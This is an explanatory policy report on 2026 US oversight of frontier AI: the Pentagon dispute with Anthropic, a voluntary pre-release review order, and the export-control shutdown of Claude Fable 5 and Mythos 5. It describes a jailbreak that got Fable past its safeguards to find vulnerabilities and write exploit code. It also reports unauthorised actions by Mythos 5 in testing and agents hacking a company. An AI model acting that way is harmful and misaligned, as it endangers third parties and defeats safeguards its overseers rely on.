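| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Position in early December | Permanently blocked | In force, rehearing requested |

Anthropic has kept its access to civilian agencies because Lin's injunction also covers those that had cut it off on Trump's orders. Its defence business is much less secure. The Pentagon has asked some contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. Mondaq says that contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as an active requirement. A contractor that wants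 to avoid trouble with the Pentagon may choose another model.

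## How did an administration opposed to AI rules come to review models before release?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Pentagon was in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic, but the model gave other officials a reason to work with the company. Less than two months after the announcement, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's safety-testing rules, signed an order inviting developers to show the government such models before release.

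### What alarmed officials about Mythos

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an intruder can use, for example to read a bank's records. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release.

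A bank can use Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own software, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. A lot therefore depends on who gets the model first, so giving defenders a head start appealed even to officials who disliked regulation.

Outside experts were impressed by Mythos, but less than its reputation would suggest. In June, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, called it "probably the best model for bug finding" but not an "unbeatable cyber God" (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). It did significantly better than other models on some security evaluations and slightly better on others, and it was especially good at writing working exploits. He said the available evaluations were "not fantastic".

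Stamos was not a neutral judge, because he works for an AI security start-up and was campaigning against the export controls on Anthropic's models. But if he is right that other models are close behind, the government had more reason to set up a review for any powerful model and less reason to single out Anthropic's.

The UK government's AI Security Institute later found a different problem in a successor model, Mythos 5. In July, it tested the model with internet access and without key cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). That result came too late to influence the June order.

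### Testing agreements and the comparison with medicines

The government already had one way to see models early. CAISI had older testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Commerce kept its agreement with Anthropic even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes this inconsistency.

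These agreements bound only the companies that had signed them, and CAISI had little money for testing. Officials also had to decide whether developers should need permission to release a model. Kevin Hassett implied that they should when he compared AI models to new medicines in May, but he backed away from the comparison within days. A drug company cannot sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. A similar system for AI would have let the government block any model's release.

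The drafters of the order rejected an FDA for AI. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order "slams the door" on the idea, which had been circulating in Washington for weeks.

### The cancelled signing

The draft that reached Trump in May asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR. Someone with knowledge of the negotiations leaked the full text, which Gizmodo published in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

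Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that Sacks took the industry's concerns directly to the president on Wednesday night. He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that other technology leaders reportedly called Trump.

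Sacks's first two arguments were in tension. If companies were already showing their models to the government, an order formalising the practice should not have delayed them much, unless officials used the full 90 days. His third argument was harder to answer because, although the draft stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, no wording could guarantee how officials would behave later.

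Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that the leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony and planned to send deputies. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. Trump's public explanation, about protecting America's lead over China, was closer to Sacks's argument.

Trump faced pressure from conservative leaders as well as the industry. Shortly before the planned signing, Bannon and more than 60 others had written to him, urging him to sign the order and calling for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" frontier models.

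Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The table compares the leaked draft with the signed text in the Federal Register.

| Provision | Leaked May draft | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce's role in consultations | Director of the standards institute | Commerce Secretary, through that director |
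| Who decides which models count as covered | NSA director, after consultation | Same |
| Benchmarks for cyber capabilities | Classified | Same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Led by the Treasury, due in 30 days | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Same wording |

The signed order cut 60 days from the review period in the leaked draft but kept almost all of the oversight advocates' scheme, though news reports described it as scaled back. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and Vance's former counsel, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The draft may have changed again between the leak and the planned ceremony, so comparing the two texts may not show everything that Trump rejected on 21 May.

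### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order opens by praising the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, then sets up a review in section 3. A model counts as a "covered frontier model", the order's central term, if the NSA director finds that it crosses a classified threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not otherwise define the term.

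The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so it would apparently not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model performed without seeing the test.

Under the framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order says these partners should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

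Because the 30 days come before the partner stage, a developer that wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October could give government testers access on 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts, so the public might get the model later in October or in December.

This arrangement closely resembles what Anthropic did in April, when it gave Mythos to selected defenders first. The main difference is that under the order, the government helps choose them. A related provision in section 2 directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

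The order does not specify what happens if testers find that a model is dangerous, and it does not provide for approval or refusal at the end of the 30 days. It calls for protections for the developer, such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and rules on how the government may use the model.

The administration had little choice but to rule out mandatory licensing in section 3(c), since the order cites no statute that would allow it. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without plausible statutory backing. But under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. If officials kept a model for 60 days, or insisted on approving its release, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. It would need a claim under a statute or the Constitution.

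The vulnerability clearinghouse in section 2(d) addresses the risk that models like Mythos could find flaws faster than engineers can fix them. The Treasury was to set it up within 30 days, with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate searches so that organisations do not get in each other's way, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

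A list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating this information and sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also said the voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Trump's order calls for more access than Biden's did, because the government examines the model itself and not just the developer's test results, but developers do not have to provide the model.

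### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline but the White House would not disclose its contents. On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

The order classifies only the benchmarking process, though the whole framework is often called classified. It does not require the government to publish the rest, so keeping that private was the administration's choice. Industry had sent back edits on an earlier draft, but officials at the August meeting did not let attendees scan or photograph the final document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). Companies have had to rely largely on memory.

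Nearly everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the White House meetings or heard about them. The main account is Axios' August article *Scoop* (2026). The table separates these leaks from the published order.

| Subject | Published order | Leaked accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks |
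| Open-weight models | No mention | Exempt |
| Developer's own use during review | No mention | Limited, with secure storage and detailed access logs |
| Trusted partners | Government and developer choose them together | No known list; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies |
| Public reporting of incidents | No mention | No process |

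The leaked definition of a covered model is looser than the one in the order. According to Axios' sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". This vagueness matters more to a smaller company trying to work out whether its next model will qualify than to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models obviously do.

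Anyone can download and customise an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays under its developer's control. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told companies on 4 August that open-weight models would be exempt from testing. The framework reportedly also states that it does not restrict open models after release.

The administration has not publicly explained the exemption, although Cairncross said that month that it wanted to support American open-source AI. There is also a practical reason for it, since a rule covering open-weight models would have applied mainly to American ones. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer its unreleased model to the NSA. But the exemption also covers some of the models that worry Washington most. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of several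 open models that rival top American products. If one of these matched Mythos at finding flaws, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day, and American agencies could test it only after its release.

The exemption was a setback for Amodei, who had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Its effect on American companies that make open models is less clear. Nolan reports that they might benefit from facing fewer hurdles than the leading companies, or lose customers who prefer a closed model that looks government-approved. Some don't know whether they could submit a model for review.

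Axios' sources said access for "employees" would be limited during the 30-day review. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use its new model while the government examined it. If so, this is probably the most demanding part of the framework, and nothing in the published order suggests it. AI companies use their unreleased models in their own work, so a month of restricted access could slow them down. The restriction would also address a real risk, because an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents hacked another company that summer. The leaks do not reveal how many employees would keep access.

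Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release. Testers would see nearly the same product as the public, but the developer would have less time to fix serious problems. By then, the developer's staff might have been using earlier versions for months.

Least is known about the trusted partners who get early access. A place on the list could be very valuable to a bank or a software company, because it could repair its systems before others knew about the flaws. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allies outside the process will have to guess how it works.

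The secrecy brought together critics who otherwise disagree about AI. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger federal rules, called the framework "the rulebook" for ensuring that companies don't endanger the public, and said it could not work if only those companies knew what was in it.

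There is a good argument for classifying the benchmarks. If they were published, foreign governments could learn what the NSA looks for, and developers could train their models to pass them. That argument applies less clearly to the rules for choosing partners or limiting employees' access.

### Is voluntary review a form of licensing?

Developers can ignore the June order without breaking the law, so it did not create a licensing system in the usual sense, where the law requires permission. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration created one anyway through its other actions. He first made the case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, writing that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one".

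Conner first notes that the government controls a secret standard and helps decide who gets models early. He then points to the export control directive that Commerce imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order, which he considers an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, saying publicly that the government had requested it. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner concludes that a programme is not really voluntary when the government punishes companies that do not comply with its requests.

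Although the request to OpenAI is well documented, the company's reason for agreeing is not. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, which seems likely, but he infers this from the timing. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, since Anthropic had limited the first release of Mythos without being ordered to.

Conner fears that officials could easily abuse this power. They could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's political content, and the public might never know. When Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare on 13 October, ten weeks after the White House meeting, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

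Some on the right also call the scheme licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, a post of 26 June 2026, described it as a "de facto involuntary" approval regime and said the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved this. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Thierer and Conner want different things, however. Conner thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and he wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

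The administration replies that companies choose whether to take part and when to release their models. The order's text supports this, since it calls the framework voluntary and counts the 30 days back from when developers "plan to release" a model to partners, which lets the developer set the schedule. Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and would be obsolete within 48 hours. He wanted a flexible structure to encourage companies and the government to share information. On this view, OpenAI simply agreed to a reasonable security request.

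The White House is right about the order, but developers have to consider more than the order. In June, Commerce showed that it was willing to use export law against a model it considered dangerous, and a company would be unwise to ignore that when deciding whether to refuse a review. This pressure is close to what Sacks had warned about in May, although it did not come from the new framework.

A formal licensing system would in some ways be better for developers, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Under the present scheme, developers cannot see the NSA's threshold, and the order gives them no right to challenge a delay. But they can still release a model without waiting for an answer, which no licensing system would allow.

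The strongest evidence for the White House's position would be a developer releasing a covered model without review and suffering no retaliation. But the threshold for coverage is classified, so outsiders might not recognise such a case.

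## Why were Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 placed under export control, and why was it lifted?

Ten days after Trump signed the order that kept pre-release review voluntary, his Commerce Secretary used export law to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Commerce withdrew the directive 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised to work more closely with the government. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic's statements, a few public posts by officials, letters that reporters have seen, and extensive anonymous briefing.

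### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive work.

That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

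Amazon had little obvious reason to hurt Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. Business Standard's *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*, a Reuters story, reports that Amazon did not confirm the conversation, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nobody has publicly named them, so outsiders can't tell whether they had found problems of their own or were competitors repeating Amazon's concerns. The Decoder reports that Cairncross responded by calling a White House meeting.

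The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that colleagues spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, and it warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

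### Why a rule about nationality ended service for everyone

Under the directive, Americans could have kept using Fable. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish them from foreign nationals in the United States.

The deemed-export rule also applies to foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking users in other countries would not have been enough. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

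Business customers made the problem harder because many of them build Claude into their own software, which sends requests to the model automatically. An Indian programmer at an American bank, for example, might use a coding tool that sent questions to Fable without his choosing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace such connections and check which employees and contractors could reach the models through them. Anthropic could not do that for every customer in one evening, and a mistake could have led to prosecution.

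Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes a US official's account of a second call that night. After reading the letter, Amodei realised that the models would have to come offline and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. If the account is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans. It comes from one unnamed official, but they had no obvious reason to invent a detail that makes the directive harder to defend.

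### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's report showed Fable identifying several software vulnerabilities. The model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It called the jailbreak narrow and said no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

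Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, since the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Stamos and other security specialists wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same issue.

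But officials had a reason to treat Fable differently from those models. One told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full abilities, so even a small gap in them raised the question of what other abilities an attacker could reach. Bypassing the safeguards on a weaker model that finds the same flaws would expose much less capability.

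The question was reasonable, but the Amazon report did not show that anyone had gained access to those abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of them, and officials have not publicly shown otherwise. They reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard that Anthropic and many security experts say no current model can meet.

### Did Anthropic refuse to cooperate?

The day after the shutdown, Sacks blamed Amodei, writing that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model", as Business Standard reports. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account, but a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

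The accounts may describe the same conversations. Anthropic thought the finding was trivial and argued the point, and officials who wanted immediate action could easily have taken this as a refusal. Their 90-minute deadline to fix or withdraw the models was in practice a demand to withdraw them, since Anthropic later needed about two weeks to build a fix that satisfied the government.

Administration officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. But the order asked only for voluntary cooperation, and the framework for reviewing models was not due until August. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company said only that it had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays a report that the administration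 had tried and failed to stop the release. Without a formal procedure, the two sides may have drawn different conclusions from the same meetings. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so at least some officials knew the model well.

Officials were already angry about who had access to the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, which the administration approved, and later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company the administration suspected of links to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis.

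The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over another company's access. Anthropic's side says Anthropic quickly removed the company after a request, without any such threat. The Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak probably explains the timing of the directive better than it explains the choice of export law. Sacks denied that the directive was connected to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

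### Who wanted the directive?

The available reports name several officials who helped bring the directive about but none who opposed it.

| Official or agency | Reported part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Directed Lutnick to call Amodei | Unnamed official, in Axios |
| Lutnick | Signed the directive; his department led the later talks | Copy of the letter; unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Bessent | Took Jassy's call; told Amodei that he was making a bad decision | Unnamed sources, in Herrera and Nolan; Politico, in Fortune |
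| Cairncross | Called the White House meeting; joined the later talks | The Decoder; unnamed sources, in Axios |
| NSA | Pushed for export controls before Fable's release | Washington Post, in Herrera and Nolan |
| Sacks | Defended the directive | His own post |

Bessent and Wiles had worked to repair relations with Anthropic that spring, so the oversight advocates had been its strongest supporters in the administration. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," one official told Axios. "They screwed us." Sacks's support for the directive is more surprising, because three weeks earlier he had opposed a 90-day voluntary review, arguing that it could slow the US down. He may have seen the directive as a one-off response to a company he had long criticised, and he said he hoped Fable would soon return to general release.

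Critics outside government included people who normally favour strict export controls. Chris McGuire, the former official who attacked the chip sales to China, called the deemed-export part "just absurd", according to Steptoe. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California objected that the directive banned even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, so the new restrictions mostly affected allies and foreign residents. But Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

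### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Co-founder Tom Brown then took a larger role. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei was hands-off (Fortune, 2026), though one of Axios' sources denied that he had ever stepped aside. A US official said that Anthropic made further fixes after its first changes did not satisfy CAISI and the NSA.

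On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the directive, writing that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), removed the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

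Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first while Fable stayed offline. The government could check every organisation on a list of Mythos users, but not every user of a product open to the public.

Commerce withdrew the rest of the directive on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick listed three promises by Anthropic in his letter: to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

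Anthropic's own post gives more detail:

- Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.
- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the government gets expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release.
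- The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easy it is to find.

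Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic was already doing. The new classifier also blocks more of Fable users' harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about this and about blocked answers to basic biology questions.

The administration says it lifted the directive because Anthropic solved the problem and the agencies approved the result one by one. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which makes it less clear how much danger the fix removed. The shutdown had also angered security experts and alarmed foreign governments. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Amodei present, allies called for cooperation on safety standards. Trump had good reason to end the shutdown once Anthropic had given him a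 result he could present as a success.

CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because the administration had just disclaimed mandatory licensing. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which other domestic and foreign partners could have Mythos.

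### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners that month, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Officials had given mixed signals about whether other companies would face similar restrictions. In mid-June, one told The Information that this was unlikely, according to Business Standard. Another told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's experience fits the second statement better. On 3 July, Axios reported that GPT-5.6 was still on hold while the company had daily technical discussions with the government. The wider release followed later that month.

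Commerce is not known to have sent OpenAI an export control letter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the limited preview "government-mandated", but Reuters describes a request. The effect was the same for most would-be users. The difference matters more to OpenAI, which could ask a court to strike down an order but would have little to challenge after agreeing to a request.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

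Reddie notes that Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 appear at first glance broad enough to cover AI systems. The department's regulations already require a licence for the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some advanced models, but Commerce does not currently enforce this requirement. The department used its letter to Anthropic to control two models without a general rule.

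The directive's legality depends largely on whether letting someone abroad use Fable counts as an export. If Commerce requires a licence for a model's weights, sending a copy to a server in Paris is clearly an export. But someone in Paris who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and the weights stay on American servers.

Its best defence is that export law exists to stop foreigners gaining dangerous abilities, and a foreign hacker who can direct Mythos to find flaws in a hospital's software has gained one, whether or not he has a copy of the model. The deemed-export rule already covers cases where nothing crosses a border, such as a foreign engineer learning a controlled process in California. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security.

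The best argument against the directive is that the act controls transfers, while Fable's users receive a service. Unlike the engineer in California, who can use what he has learned elsewhere, a user can't rebuild Fable and loses access when Anthropic closes the account. The regulations define a deemed export as the release of technology or source code, and someone who sends the model a question normally sees neither the weights nor the code. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress did not design these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. He also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

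The directive looks strongest as applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, who may work directly with the weights and code, and weakest as applied to ordinary customers. Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei would hurt the government's case, because an export law is a poor basis for withdrawing a product from Americans. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions, so under the government's reading of the law, a developer that lets anyone in the world download its model could face fewer limits than one that keeps control of its model and watches for misuse.

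### What a court could have done

Anthropic would have struggled to get a court to consider most of these arguments. The 2018 act exempts the decisions Commerce makes under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency for acting unreasonably or skipping required steps. Companies can still claim that the government violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its legal powers, but judges rarely accept the second claim.

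Anthropic therefore could not easily have sued on the grounds that officials misjudged the jailbreak, gave their evidence only verbally, or allowed 90 minutes for a response. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, Judge Lin examined whether Hegseth had followed the required procedure and found that he had not.

A lawsuit might also have taken too long. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon, and Commerce withdrew the export directive after 18 days. The company was preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to settle. No court ruled on the directive before it ended.

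### Michael's threat in October

The administration has since suggested that it could use export controls again. In October, Emil Michael said in an interview that the government would use a range of executive tools, including export controls, to check AI companies that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). Michael cannot impose these controls himself because Commerce issues them, but as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force he works with officials who can.

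His threat goes further than the June directive. Lutnick acted over a reported security problem in two named models, but this threat could apply to an uncooperative company even if its models aren't dangerous. Developers also can't be sure what cooperation requires, because the review framework is unpublished.

If Commerce carried out the threat by restricting a developer's model after a quarrel with officials, the developer could cite Michael's words in court as evidence that the government was punishing it, much as Anthropic used officials' statements against the Pentagon. But the model could be offline for weeks before a judge ruled.

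## Can the president use emergency powers to make developers disclose their models?

When Emil Michael threatened uncooperative AI companies in October, he mentioned export controls and a range of other executive tools. Lawyers asking what else the president could use look first at the Defense Production Act (DPA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president could probably use the DPA to make developers report their test results, as Biden did. He would have a much weaker case for demanding the models themselves, and a weaker one still for ordering a company to retrain its model. No court has ruled on any of these demands.

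### Orders, threats and ideas

Only Biden has used either law to order developers to disclose information about their models. The table lists the main orders, threats and reported discussions in the executive branch.

| Date | Who | What they wanted | Status | Power named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Biden | Reports on the most powerful models | Order, revoked Jan 2025 | DPA |
| Feb 2026 | Hegseth | Claude without Anthropic's two limits | Threat, not carried out | DPA |
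| May 2026 | White House officials | First access to new models | Reported option; became voluntary | None |
| Oct 2026 | Michael | Cooperation from AI companies | Threat | Export controls, among others |
| Nov 2026 | Pentagon leaders | Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia | Alleged discussion, denied | DPA |

The reporting duty in section 4.2 of Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected, but they did not have to hand over the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location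 and computing power.

According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the reports were about to begin in late January 2024. That September, Commerce proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later.

Hegseth's threat in February 2026 was meant to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, not to make it disclose information. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that Hegseth was probably relying on the part of the act that compels companies to accept contracts. Rozenshtein calls this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's request for information.

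In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to new models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) read this as a possible mandate and argued that the president had no clear authority to impose one. Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House the year before. Kevin Hassett's comparison of new models to new medicines also implied that review would be mandatory, but the draft order that leaked later that month already made it voluntary. No draft requiring review has become public.

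Officials have since used firmer language without naming a law. The Super Intelligence Force called reporting security incidents a duty in a statement to Axios, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which mentions no penalty for failing to report.

Advocates and legislators have made their own proposals. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information before deployment. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Both bills would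 create new powers, so the president would not have to interpret existing ones more broadly.

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, during the Korean War, and let four of its seven titles expire in 1953. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says they covered the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. The lapsed requisition power would have been the most natural basis for taking a model from its developer.

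Title I, the most coercive part of the act today, gives the president two powers. The first is to make a company fill government orders before anyone else's. For an AI developer, this would mean serving the Pentagon's requests first when computing power is short. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software.

Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and Rozenshtein notes that both Trump and Biden used these broader powers for medical supplies during the pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, describes the allocation power's wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when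 no one is watching", but he has found that presidents have barely used the power since Korea.

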